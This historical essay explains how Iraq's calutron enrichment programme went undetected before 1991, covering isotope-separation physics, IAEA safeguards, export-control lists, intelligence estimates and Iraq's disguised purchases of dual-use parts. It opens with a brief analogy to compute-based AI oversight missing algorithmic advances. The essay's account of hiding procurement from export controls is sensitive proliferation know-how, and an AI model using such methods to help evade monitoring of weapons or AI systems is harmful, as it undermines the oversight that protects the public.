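# How Iraq's calutron programme went unnoticed before 1991, and what the case says about monitoring AI by compute

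## Ways to enrich uranium, and what outsiders could see of each

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret programme to make material for atomic bombs. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a machine called a calutron uses a magnetic field to separate the two main kinds of uranium atom. The United States had used calutrons to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but stopped using them to produce bomb material soon after the Second World War. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992), who had both served on the international inspection teams, estimated that the equipment and staff for the Iraqi effort were worth 5 to 10 billion dollars between 1981 and 1991, and that it employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Western intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was trying to buy parts for a different enrichment machine, the gas centrifuge, but did not identify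 the calutrons. A defector, satellite photographs and inspectors on the ground exposed them in mid-1991, after the Gulf War.

Monitors who watch for one way of doing something may miss another. Some governments now use computing power to decide which artificial intelligence systems need oversight, and they might similarly miss advances that come from better algorithms or data. How well the comparison holds depends on the details of the Iraqi case, starting with the physics of uranium.

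### Why the material is the hard part

In a nuclear explosion, a neutron splits an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further atoms in a chain reaction. The materials used in practice are enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which is slightly lighter. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. Uranium with 20 per cent or more uranium-235 counts as highly enriched, and weapons usually use about 90 per cent. Reactors make plutonium from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the radioactive used fuel.

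The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides a bomb programme into three stages: making the material, building a weapon around it, and preparing a missile or aircraft to deliver it. It ranks making the material as the hardest. The basic principles of weapon design had been public for decades, but the material takes large specialised plants that are likely to cost many times as much as the other components. Those plants also give outsiders their best chance of noticing a programme, since work on the weapon itself leaves far fewer signs. A minimal programme would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Iraq spent more than twenty times the minimum, partly because it pursued several enrichment methods at once and partly because it was hiding them.

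Enrichment is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The main difference a plant can use is weight, and uranium-238 is only about 1.3 per cent heavier. Enrichment also takes a lot of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, sets its "significant quantity" at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. A tonne of natural uranium holds about seven kilograms of uranium-235, so even a plant that wasted nothing would have to process more than three tonnes, and real plants waste a good deal.

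### How a calutron sorts atoms

Heat turns a uranium compound into vapour, and an electric discharge knocks an electron off some of the atoms, turning them into positively charged ions. A high voltage pulls the ions out as a beam into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet, whose field bends the beam into a circle. Heavier ions follow a slightly wider circle than lighter ones, so after half a turn the two kinds arrive at slightly different places, where a collector catches them in separate pockets.

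Two textbook formulas give the size of the effect. In a magnetic field of strength B, an ion with charge q, mass m and speed v moves on a circle of radius

r = mv / (qB)

All the ions have crossed the same voltage V, so they all carry the same energy, ½mv² = qV. The heavier ones are therefore slower, with v = √(2qV/m). Putting this speed into the first formula gives

r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

The radius of an ion's path grows with the square root of its mass, so the radii for uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ by roughly 0.6 per cent (√(238/235) ≈ 1.0064). On a circle one metre across, the two isotopes land about six millimetres apart.

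Six millimetres would be enough if the beam stayed sharp, but real beams spread because the ions set off in slightly different directions and their positive charges repel one another. This repulsion, called space charge, seemed before 1941 to limit the method to laboratory samples. According to Berkeley Lab, Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron (an early particle accelerator) at Berkeley, guessed correctly that negative particles formed in the thin remaining air would hold the beam together. In December 1941 a modified cyclotron magnet delivered a uranium beam of 5 microamperes to the collector. At that strength, a machine collects only about five micrograms of uranium-235 in a sixteen-hour day.

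### Oak Ridge, and why the United States stopped

In September 1942 the managers of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb effort, had to commit money to enrichment methods that had not yet produced a useful amount of enriched uranium. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, explained their reasoning in the official account that the US government released in August 1945. The Nuclear Weapon Archive has its chapter on calutrons, *Chapter XI. Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*. The rival methods, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, looked feasible but would need hundreds of successive stages, and neither had separated an appreciable quantity. Calutrons had separated milligrams and needed very few stages, since each pass separates much more. Only cost and time were in doubt. Smyth wrote that if one unit could separate ten milligrams a day, a hundred million units could separate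 a ton. The method looked "very expensive, but it also looked certain and relatively quick". Because calutrons were small units, the builders could also start with some, improve the design, and add more.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, authorised a production plant in November 1942, and construction of Y-12, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, began early in 1943. Its larger "alpha" calutrons partly enriched natural uranium, and its smaller "beta" calutrons brought the product to weapon grade. Y-12 had more than 1,152 production machines, according to a history column from the plant, and a peak workforce of 22,000, according to the Nuclear Museum. Because copper was scarce in wartime, the Treasury lent the project about 14,700 tons of silver for the magnet coils.

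Much of that labour was chemical work. According to the Y-12 column, only 4 per cent of the uranium that went into a calutron ended up in the receivers. The other 96 per cent coated the inside of the machine, and chemists had to wash it off, purify it and feed it back. A calutron plant is therefore also a large chemical works, which affects what neighbours might notice.

Calutrons supplied enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. By the end they were fed partly enriched uranium from K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant on the same reservation. Once K-25 and its successor could do all the enrichment themselves, calutrons were no longer worth running, because they needed too many people and too much electricity for each kilogram. Groves's project shut down the alpha machines in September 1945 and ordered all but one group of beta machines to close in December 1946, after spending about 570 million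 in 1940s dollars on the method. A few calutrons went on separating isotopes for medicine and research until 1998. The Soviet Union also ran a pilot plant, but decided in 1950, when its diffusion plants were working, not to build a full-scale one.

Two nuclear powers had tried calutrons and preferred other methods, and by the 1980s calutrons were commonly called obsolete. But those states had judged them on cost, because they wanted a great deal of material as cheaply as possible. A government that wants enough for a few bombs and will pay heavily for it has less reason to rule them out. Iraq had cheap electricity and large hydroelectric stations that stood idle much of the time, as Davis and Kay point out. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, objected to the word "obsolete" because computers and accelerator technology had advanced in 46 years and could transform the method,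 "providing economy is not a prime objective". Thorne led one of the inspection teams and was writing with hindsight, but a 1982 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had already suggested that calutrons might attract a country with plenty of cash, spare electricity and a large labour force. The report listed twenty countries that had done research on calutrons, mostly on a small scale for civilian ends, and Iraq was not among them.

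The Americans had also stopped guarding much of the knowledge. Within days of Hiroshima, Smyth's chapter described the principle, the main contractors and the reasons for choosing the method, though he withheld the engineering. Scientific papers followed. *Calutron Revisited* (Ivey, 2005) quotes the physicist William Parkins on one that explained how dense ion beams hold together, which the journal received in February 1942 and printed in December 1947, after declassification. According to Davis and Kay, Iraq's engineers started from unclassified Manhattan Project data but still had to work through several generations of prototypes by trial and error.

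### What shows from outside

The two competing methods start from a gas, uranium hexafluoride. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Each barrier enriches the gas only slightly, so the gas must pass through a very long chain of them. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins very fast and drives the heavier molecules towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Many centrifuges working together form a cascade.

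An outsider, whether a satellite analyst, a customs officer or a visiting engineer, would see different things in each case.

| Sign | Calutrons | Gas centrifuges | Gaseous diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large halls for magnets and vacuum tanks; nine main process buildings at Y-12 | Small; Davis and Kay judge even a thousand machines or more relatively easy to hide | Very large, because of the long chain of stages |
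| Electricity | Very high, with heavy substations close to the halls | Low | Very high |
| Heat | Considerable at production scale, once the machines run | Slight | Considerable at production scale |
| Chemical works | Extensive: feed preparation, and recovery of the uranium that misses the collector | A plant to make uranium hexafluoride | A plant to make uranium hexafluoride |
| Specialised imports | Magnet iron, vacuum equipment and electronics, nearly all with ordinary uses | High-strength materials and precision machinery, some of it made for centrifuge work alone | Barriers, and pumps that resist a corrosive gas |

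A calutron plant is conspicuous on the ground but hard to spot in trade records. Centrifuge plants are easier to find through trade records. The Office of Technology Assessment expected advanced centrifuge plants to be small, efficient and particularly difficult to detect from a distance. If so, the best hope of finding one is to trace the parts its builders buy. That method was sensible for centrifuges but poor for calutrons.

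Even a good photograph would not necessarily have revealed a calutron plant, because many ordinary factories also have big buildings, a heavy power supply and a chemical plant next door. Heat is no more specific a sign. According to the reference article *Uranium Signatures*, it might give away an inefficient enrichment plant at a scale of perhaps ten bombs' worth a year, but is most useful for tracking when a known plant starts and stops. Heat also appears only when the machines run. The article concludes that the heat discharge at Tarmiya, the first of Iraq's two production sites, might well have been observable once operation had begun, but only a handful of separators were working there when the war came.

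### Safeguards and export controls before 1991

Several bodies monitored Iraq or later investigated what it had done. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared reactors for years. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC) brought US agencies together to assess foreign nuclear programmes. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) only in April 1991, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to help the IAEA with nuclear inspections.

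The IAEA's inspections before the war rested on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Iraq had joined in 1969. A member without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and puts its nuclear material under safeguards, a system of accounts, seals, cameras and regular visits. Inspectors check that none of the declared material has gone missing. They did this well, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that diverting material from inspected civil plants was neither the easiest nor the most efficient way to a bomb. A state that wanted a bomb therefore had good reason to build separate plants and not declare them. The treaty obliged it to declare everything, but gave the agency no "hunting license", as the Office put it, to check that there were no undeclared plants. By tradition the accounts also left out uranium ore and concentrate, and began only once a plant had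 converted the uranium into a form fit for enrichment or for making fuel.

Twice a year, inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, south of Baghdad. Thorne estimates that the areas they visited took up little more than a quarter of the site. During the early 1980s, Iraqi engineers were building and testing calutrons elsewhere on the site.

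The IAEA had one stronger tool, the power to ask for a "special inspection" of any site, declared or not. It never used this power in Iraq before the war, and Davis and Kay found no record that any treaty member had asked it to or had supplied data that would justify doing so. The agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services, and those services would not have offered it their information. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the same limits, and it had no tie to the agency that might bias its account, unlike Kay, who defends the agency and had been an IAEA official.

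The other barrier was export controls, which worked by lists. The treaty forbids members to supply other states with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material unless safeguards cover the material that results, but it doesn't define the phrase. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a meaning, led by the Swiss professor the committee is named after. They produced a "trigger list", so called because the sale of an item on it triggers the demand for safeguards. The committee's decisions are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export rules. After India's nuclear test in 1974, several industrial countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed to withhold complete systems such as reprocessing plants, centrifuges and diffusion equipment.

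The revisions of the trigger list show where the suppliers' attention went. NTI's *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, dates them:

- November 1977: equipment for making heavy water, which some reactors need
- February 1984: gas centrifuges
- August 1985: a fuller description of reprocessing plants
- February 1990: a fuller description of gaseous diffusion equipment

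None of them was about electromagnetic separation. The committee next revised the enrichment section in 1994, three years after inspectors found Iraq's calutrons.

One reason for the gap was probably that no supplier sold calutrons for enrichment, so there was no trade to regulate. The wording of the rules also contributed. A rule about equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work can cover a centrifuge rotor, which has hardly any other use, but is much harder to apply to dual-use items such as vacuum pumps, power supplies and rough iron castings, which have civilian as well as weapons uses. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that calutron technology had been easier to obtain than centrifuge or diffusion systems. Davis and Kay went further and described all the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics for the method as uncontrolled goods that any research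 laboratory could buy. However, a production plant needs more of them than any laboratory does, and Davis and Kay left open whether Iraq's quantities should have made the intelligence agencies suspicious.

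## What intelligence agencies wrote before and during the war

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991) is the source of much of what is public about American estimates of Iraq's nuclear programme before the calutrons were discovered. John Kriese, who ran the agency's nuclear energy division and chaired the JAEIC, used them to brief a House subcommittee on 24 April 1991, eight weeks after the Gulf War ended and a few weeks before the first UN inspectors reached Iraq. He quoted one estimate and paraphrased two later papers, so what outsiders know of these documents depends largely on what he chose to include and what the censors left in.

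### Two known sites and a trail of purchases

In 1989 and 1990, according to Kriese, the United States knew of only two places in Iraq with nuclear activities. Tuwaitha had reactors, fuel and radiochemistry laboratories, and "a possible reprocessing facility", which would extract plutonium from used fuel. Al Qaim, a phosphate plant some 300 kilometres north-west of Baghdad, recovered uranium as a by-product and turned it into a concentrate called yellowcake. Kriese listed no enrichment work at either place, although Iraqi engineers had been testing calutrons at Tuwaitha since the early 1980s.

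In November 1989 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast, National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 36.2. An NIE is the most formal kind of American intelligence judgement, and dissenting agencies can record their views in it. The majority thought Iraq could probably develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign technical help. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy put the earliest date in the late 1990s, even with that help. The agencies also considered a path of two to four years, but called it highly unlikely because Iraq would need both substantial foreign assistance and a clandestine source of weapons-grade material. They may have been thinking of theft or a purchase abroad. Davis and Kay report that Iraq began installing production calutrons at Tarmiya in January 1990, which would have given it a clandestine source at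 home if they had worked as designed.

Kriese did not go through the evidence for the estimate, at least in the released text. *Early Western Assessments* (1998), a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes how Western analysts were reasoning at the time but does not identify its source documents. Iraq was buying nuclear-related equipment it did not immediately need, partly through front companies. From mid-1988 at the latest, its agents were looking for centrifuge parts and know-how in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France, and they already had confidential data on German centrifuges. Iraq had no nuclear power stations, working or under construction, so it had no civil use for an enrichment plant. Analysts therefore felt certain that it meant to build a secret centrifuge plant and make weapons-grade uranium. Since Iraq was still at an early stage with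 centrifuges, they thought it unlikely to succeed before 1995 without significant support from abroad.

The analysts were right that Iraq wanted a bomb. Their estimate of when it could have one was weaker, because they based it only on Iraq's progress with centrifuges. If Iraq was further along with another machine, the estimated date was too late, and the analysts could not detect that progress from purchases of centrifuge parts.

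They did consider one alternative, chemical enrichment, which exploits a very slight difference in how the two isotopes behave in certain reactions. French engineers had developed a version of it. At the time of the war, most Western analysts believed that Iraq's chemical enrichment facility, in Building 90 at Tuwaitha, did not yet work. According to FAS, the French disagreed. Inspectors later found only laboratory experiments and no plans for a production plant, so the French had overrated it. They probably paid it more attention because Iraqi negotiators had been pressing for technical details of the French process, supposedly to buy a licence. The warning about centrifuges had also come from countries where Iraqis were shopping, but calutrons had no sellers who could raise a similar warning.

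Early in 1990 the authorities uncovered and stopped Iraqi attempts to get centrifuge parts from German and Swiss sources. At about the same time, a sting operation at Heathrow airport in London caught Iraq's buyers trying to obtain special capacitors, which store electrical charge and release it very quickly. The capacitors suited the detonators of a nuclear weapon so well that Kriese called them the first "direct" evidence of an Iraqi effort to design one. Until then, analysts had mostly inferred Iraq's purpose from its purchases and ambitions. *Proliferation Watch*, Burr and Richelson's collection of American estimates from 1977 to 2001, includes a CIA study whose analysts saw "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on a weapons capability, but thought that seeking one would fit its wish to dominate the region. The capacitors helped to settle the question of purpose, but analysts could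 not learn from them where Iraq would get its uranium.

### After the invasion of Kuwait

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the prospect of an Iraqi bomb, until then a concern for the mid-1990s, became urgent. Iraq already had some highly enriched uranium in the fuel that foreign suppliers had delivered for its research reactors, which IAEA inspectors checked. If it was willing to break its treaty promises openly, it could take that fuel and skip the enrichment stage.

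In September 1990, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for British ministers, forecast how long Iraq would need to build nuclear weapons without significant outside help. The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016 on Britain's part in the 2003 war, quotes the forecast. Iraq would need at least three years to set up a plant for bomb material, one more year to make enough for a single device, and at least another year for a stockpile of three or four weapons, which meant 1995 at the earliest. The committee had assumed that Iraq was "using only a centrifuge route". This is the clearest evidence of a fixation on centrifuges in any estimate from before the 1991 war, because the dates depended on that assumption.

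The British committee's assessment of the reactor fuel was far more alarming, though heavily hedged. It judged it "conceivable" that Iraq could have an untested bomb by the end of 1990, with a yield of about 20 kilotonnes, roughly that of the Nagasaki bomb, if Iraq had diverted the fuel, recovered the uranium and made enough progress with the other parts of a weapon.

The JAEIC studied the same danger and published its paper in November. In Kriese's paraphrase, the committee found that Iraq had enough safeguarded material for at least one device, and the equipment to recover the highly enriched uranium from the fuel. It thought Iraq had probably not finished the work needed to be sure of a design, and concluded that it did not then have one. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes an American estimate from the period that Iraq could build a device from such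 material in six months to a year, though it would be too big to deliver by missile. That article is a secondary source and may be quoting a different paper from the one Kriese described.

The JAEIC also reaffirmed the dates in NIE 36.2, provided Iraq was not running a crash programme. Iraq was running one. After the invasion, its leaders had ordered engineers to turn the safeguarded fuel into a bomb, and inspectors learned the full story only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The analysts had identified the right danger without knowing that Iraq had already acted on it. They could study the danger closely because the IAEA kept accounts of the fuel, but no accounts existed for the material Iraq hoped to make itself.

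The *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), by a presidential commission on the American intelligence failures over Iraq, gives a different reason for the late dates of November 1990. It reports that analysts thought Iraq unlikely to have a weapon until the late 1990s because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. This goes further than Kriese's version, and it puts the date where the State Department and the Department of Energy had put it a year earlier. The strength of the analysts' reason depended on how likely the agencies were to detect a coordinated programme if there was one. By their own count they knew of two sites, and Iraq was building its calutron plants elsewhere.

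### What the planners bombed

The list of bombing targets also shows what the agencies believed. In some ways it is better evidence than the written estimates, because an air force that knew of an enrichment plant would have wanted to destroy it. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force and published in 1993, reconstructs the list from the planners' folders. On 16 January 1991, hours before the bombing began, the list contained two nuclear targets, Tuwaitha and Al Qaim, the same two sites Kriese named for 1989 and 1990. By the end of October, inspectors had uncovered 21 facilities.

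Tarmiya and its twin at Ash Sharqat, in northern Iraq, already had reference numbers in the military's catalogue of foreign installations, but the people choosing targets did not know that either site had anything to do with uranium. They also did not know that Iraq was working on the design of its bomb at Al Atheer, and they added that site to the target list only in the last days of the war.

During the war analysts identified Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory, and planners listed it as a "suspected" nuclear site. According to Davis and Kay, an accident persuaded them of its importance. Early in the war an American aircraft, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment from it. Analysts could tell from this that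 the building mattered to Iraq, but not what the equipment did. Large air raids later destroyed the site, and Iraqi staff said that B-52 bombers took part.

Accounts differ on why Ash Sharqat was bombed. Davis and Kay write that it was hit because its buildings were identical to Tarmiya's, while the Gulf War Air Power Survey says it was attacked as a suspected ballistic missile site. Both could be true, since a missile factory was one of the two explanations for Tarmiya, but the Survey worked from the targeting records and is the safer guide to what planners thought. It also cites a memo dated 2 March 1991, a few days after the fighting stopped, that lists Ash Sharqat among eight nuclear targets to hit if the bombing resumed. Somebody had therefore connected the site with the nuclear programme by then, but the Survey could not establish that anyone had understood its part in separating isotopes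 before the war ended.

On 14 February, midway through the campaign, the JAEIC issued a damage report in which, for the first time in Kriese's account, the agencies named suspected nuclear sites beyond Tuwaitha and Al Qaim. They listed two areas for testing high explosives, a "suspect research center" in Baghdad, an unidentified production facility at Mosul, and a "suspect centrifuge production facility" at Samarra. Again, they assumed that a suspected enrichment site used centrifuges. Tarmiya is absent from the released list, although bombers had probably hit it by then. Its absence proves little, because the censors' mark beside the list cites an exemption for restricted nuclear data.

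The agencies also failed to recognise a centrifuge site. In October 1991, Reuters' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* quoted a Pentagon spokesman's explanation that American aircraft had never attacked a site called Furat because it was thought to be a general industrial plant. Reuters also relayed a *New York Times* report that Furat was producing centrifuges. An assumption that Iraq would use centrifuges cannot explain why the agencies missed this site. There, at least, the difficulty was working out what the buildings were used for, whatever the enrichment method. Intelligence on Iraq's missile work had the same weakness. The Gulf War Air Power Survey concludes that Western agencies were apparently unaware of the longer-range Al-Hussein missile until scores of them began falling on Iranian cities in 1988.

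By the last days of the war, the list of nuclear targets had grown to eight, and the Defense Intelligence Agency counted five as destroyed, two as damaged and one as still operating. But analysts could assess damage only at sites they knew about, and the count left out more than half of the facilities that inspectors later found. The Survey considers it unlikely that wartime intelligence could have given as full a picture as inspectors got from months on the ground, which seems fair. But it criticises the planners for not asking how far Iraqi concealment might defeat even accurate bombing.

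### The April briefing and its blacked-out passages

On 24 April Kriese told the subcommittee that Iraq could not produce a nuclear device in the near term. He admitted that the agencies did not know where the safeguarded fuel was, but he was confident because all the known facilities that could recover uranium from it had been damaged. His agency judged that the war had delayed a bomb made from Iraq's own material until "the next century".

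The released notes do not mention electromagnetic separation, the method calutrons use, but they are incomplete. Near the start, Kriese described the kind of intelligence the United States had on the Iraqi programme, and censors removed that passage. It might have shown how much he relied on photographs, informants, intercepted messages or customs records, and so which kind of source had failed. The Gulf War Air Power Survey also has whole footnotes deleted, including the one supporting its statement that prewar intelligence had correctly judged that Iraq did not have a working weapon.

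A blacked-out line could in principle hold a warning about calutrons. Kriese's forecast doesn't settle the question, because bombers had wrecked both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat by April, and an analyst might have reached the same conclusion with or without knowing about the calutrons. The presidential commission's *Case Study* is better evidence, because the commission had uncensored access to all the documents that the agencies used for their judgements on Iraq's weapons. It describes the agencies as surprised after the war by the range of enrichment technologies Iraq had been pursuing, and quotes a later finding that the programme went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". It remains possible that an individual analyst raised the idea and colleagues dismissed it, but any such warning is absent from the conclusions that the agencies passed on.

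Less is public about what other governments thought. British assumptions are public because later inquiries quoted them. The FAS summary includes the French view on chemical enrichment and a good deal about Iraqi purchasing in Germany that probably came from German officials. Israeli estimates from these years are harder to trace, although Israel was worried enough about the programme to bomb the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981.

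### How far out the dates were

After the war, British analysts concluded that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993 if the fighting had not interrupted it. The Iraq Inquiry describes this as two years earlier than the pre-war assessment, but it seems to compare the post-war date for a first weapon with the pre-war date for a stockpile. The September 1990 figures made a first device possible in late 1994, so the gap between the two dates for a first weapon is closer to one year. The American majority's estimate of "mid-to-late 1990s" was perhaps two to six years later than 1993.

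Other postwar estimates also point to the early 1990s. Zimmerman (1993), in *Iraq's Nuclear Achievements*, a report for the US Congress, judged that in January 1991 Iraq was six months to two years from having enough undeclared material for at least one weapon. Davis and Kay's article gives 18 to 30 months. But these figures assume that Iraq would have solved its remaining problems. Davis and Kay admired the engineering, but did not know whether Iraq could have brought all the planned machines at Tarmiya, most of which were not yet in place, up to their design performance. If the calutrons had performed worse than planned, as new machinery often does, the prewar dates might have turned out about right, for reasons the forecasters had not considered.

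US estimates of when Iraq might field a weapon were cautious partly because of the standard they used. The Gulf War Air Power Survey reports that they reflected how long it would take to build a weapon comparable, especially in reliability, to those of established nuclear powers. It adds that Iraq's designers might not have cared about meeting that standard. Assessments of the cost of calutrons also relied on the standards of a large nuclear power.

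Specialists outside government did no better. The Gulf War Air Power Survey cites Michael Eisenstadt's 1990 study for the Washington Institute, a think tank, for the West's pre-war belief that the weapons programme had lain mostly dormant after the Osirak raid until the late 1980s, when evidence emerged that Pakistan and Brazil had built centrifuge plants in Iraq. Inspectors later pieced together the history of an enrichment effort that had started soon after the raid and included calutrons from early on.

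Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major intelligence error, and blame national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts alike. This was partly a defence of Kay's old employer, the IAEA, but the independent experts did overlook the method too, even though they had no secret sources to mislead them and no official line to follow. Some experts on nuclear technology still found it hard to believe how much Iraq relied on calutrons even after inspectors had begun to grasp it.

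## What Iraq bought, and which purchases raised alarms

The American and British estimates of 1989 and 1990 relied heavily on what Iraq was buying abroad. Iraq was seeking equipment for several enrichment methods, mainly centrifuges and calutrons, but nearly all the purchases that alarmed Western governments were for centrifuges.

### Centrifuge parts and the men who knew how to use them

Iraq began its centrifuge work in 1987 with an old, inefficient American design that had never been secret. By early 1988 its engineers were struggling to make the parts and to run their test machines. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a history on the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, describes how they got past these problems. The Institute for Science and International Security compiled it from German court cases and interviews with people involved.

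Iraq had bought a half share in H+H Metalform, a German company whose machines shaped thin-walled metal tubes for missiles and could do the same for centrifuges. An Iraqi official says he asked H+H for help with centrifuges early in 1988. Dietrich Hinze, one of its owners, says the requests were vaguer. Hinze took Walter Busse, a retired engineer, to Baghdad, where Iraqi officials showed them about 120 drawings. Busse recognised some of the parts because he had run centrifuge production at the German firm MAN for Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. He advised the Iraqis which companies to approach, including a Swiss maker of machine tools, and recommended a former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, who felt that MAN had underpaid and undervalued him. In August 1988 Stemmler flew to Baghdad with a stack of centrifuge documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick, some of them classified.

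The authorities were slow to stop this trade. H+H signed a contract worth 6.3 million marks in December 1988, and the machinery reached Iraq by truck a year later. German and Swiss officials stopped a shipment of partly made centrifuge components in July 1990, according to *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a digest of press articles that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) compiled without checking their accuracy. A month later, the trade embargo that followed the invasion of Kuwait held up a consignment of Swiss tubing.

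By then journalists and German officials were asking Stemmler where in Iraq he had worked. The test building was at Rashdiya, north of Baghdad, but his hosts had driven him there by a roundabout route, and he said it was in the south-east of the city. Inspectors did not find the site until after the war, and did not understand its importance until 1995. Western governments therefore had good evidence that Iraq was working on centrifuges, but poor evidence of where.

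Anyone who looked closely at some of the equipment could have guessed its purpose. In its report on the eighth inspection, the IAEA (1991) listed machine tools that came with fittings for making particular centrifuge parts. It concluded that at least the middlemen must have known, or could reasonably have worked out, what the equipment was for.

### The Heathrow capacitors

The capacitors that officials intercepted at Heathrow in 1990 were a small purchase. Iraq's industry ministry had accepted an offer from a British company, Euromac, to supply about eighty of them for 10,500 dollars, according to a Foreign Ministry statement that the IAEA published. The ministry said they were for a laser and had many industrial and scientific uses, but Western officials thought they were meant for a bomb.

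Iraq kept looking for capacitors after the sting operation. In 1989 it had bought 150 of a lower grade from a Californian company, and its engineers later upgraded them, according to CNS. They probably weren't good enough for a weapon, since inspectors found that Iraq was still having trouble with this part of the design. That purchase seems to have passed without comment, even though Iraq's attempt to buy the better grade led to the sting.

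### Iron, copper and power supplies for calutrons

Iraq spent far more on goods for its calutrons. Export controls did not cover these goods, but Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the programme, still told his staff to hide the purpose of their purchases from suppliers, according to the same website's *EMIS Procurement* (EMIS stands for electromagnetic isotope separation).

The magnets needed thousands of tonnes of iron, much of which Iraq could not make itself. IAEA inspectors reconstructed one purchase in detail. The Iraqi State Electric Establishment ordered six heavy iron pieces from a large West European foundry. At about the same time, another European company, which turned out to be a middleman, ordered 28 pieces from the same foundry. Six of these were identical to the pieces in the Iraqi order, and twelve were halves of the same shape. The foundry shipped the middleman's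 pieces to a German port, and from there they went to Iraq, where workshops machined them into their final form. The inspectors judged that the iron gave "no clue" to its use before this machining. Even the Iraqi workshops may not have known what the pieces were for, since the people who brought the plans and materials did not identify themselves and took everything away afterwards. The foundry's managers said they would have received a larger order if they could have met the delivery dates, so the inspectors inferred that other foundries had taken part. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks later counted six European suppliers and more than 5,600 tonnes of iron.

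Power supplies were a harder problem, because calutrons need a steady high voltage and few companies make suitable equipment. Iraqi engineers feared that a large order would make a supplier's government suspicious, so they bought about forty units from seven companies in four countries, with a cover story for each order, and copied some of the units at home. Tarmiya alone needed almost 1,500. In December 1988 an Iraqi purchasing office ordered six from Universal Voltronics, an American company, in a contract worth about a million dollars that included training for Iraqi engineers. The office told the company by letter that the units were for heating equipment and electrical testing. The company accepted this, although five of the six were stable enough for calutrons.

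In 1990 another American firm, in New York State, delivered four high-voltage units that US Customs had cleared without review. The firm later said that the units were not precise enough for calutrons as delivered, and that Iraq would have needed better regulators from elsewhere.

In 1989, customs officers became suspicious of 27 large vacuum pumps that Iraq had ordered from a company in Rochester, New York, and seized them. *Does Iraq have the bomb?* (Hallam, 1991), an article by a Friends of the Earth campaigner, reports that Iraq said the pumps were for making vegetable oil, while the US Commerce Department thought them better suited to enriching uranium. The department was right about enrichment, but centrifuges also run in a vacuum, so the pumps fitted analysts' existing belief that Iraq was pursuing centrifuges. Specialists did not conclude that the pumps had probably been for calutrons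 until the calutrons came to light. Iraqi engineers later claimed that they could buy enough pumps for Tarmiya without arousing suspicion. They did obtain pumps from Germany, Switzerland and Japan, but their claim leaves out the seizure in Rochester.

Iraq also hired a Yugoslav state company to design and build Tarmiya, under a contract worth more than 100 million dollars. The company worked on the site from 1986, on the understanding that it would be a factory for heavy military equipment. Its staff noticed that their Iraqi supervisor often had to consult someone else on technical questions, and guessed that another company, probably West European, was supplying the technology. They rarely asked what a particular building was for, and could not enter a group of buildings after handing it over.

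### How control lists shaped the evidence

Some purchases drew more attention than others partly because of how officials learned about exports. In the United States, a company had to apply to the Commerce Department for a licence to export an item on a control list. The department could consult other agencies, and an interagency group was supposed to review sensitive nuclear cases. Millhollin (1992), an American critic of these exports, describes a "Nuclear Referral List" of equipment that the weapons laboratories considered especially useful for making bombs. Each application left a record that an analyst could compare with others, but unlisted items needed no application and so usually left no record.

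Even a sale that the seller reported might be missing from the government's list of approved exports. The Los Angeles Times (1991) interviewed Ronald Waugaman, an American exporter who had told the Commerce and State departments and the Customs Service about a sale to Iraq's state electrical ministry. He said officials told him there was no problem as long as the buyer stated a civilian use. According to people who knew the list, which covered 1.5 billion dollars of exports to Iraq approved between 1985 and 1990, his sale was not on it.

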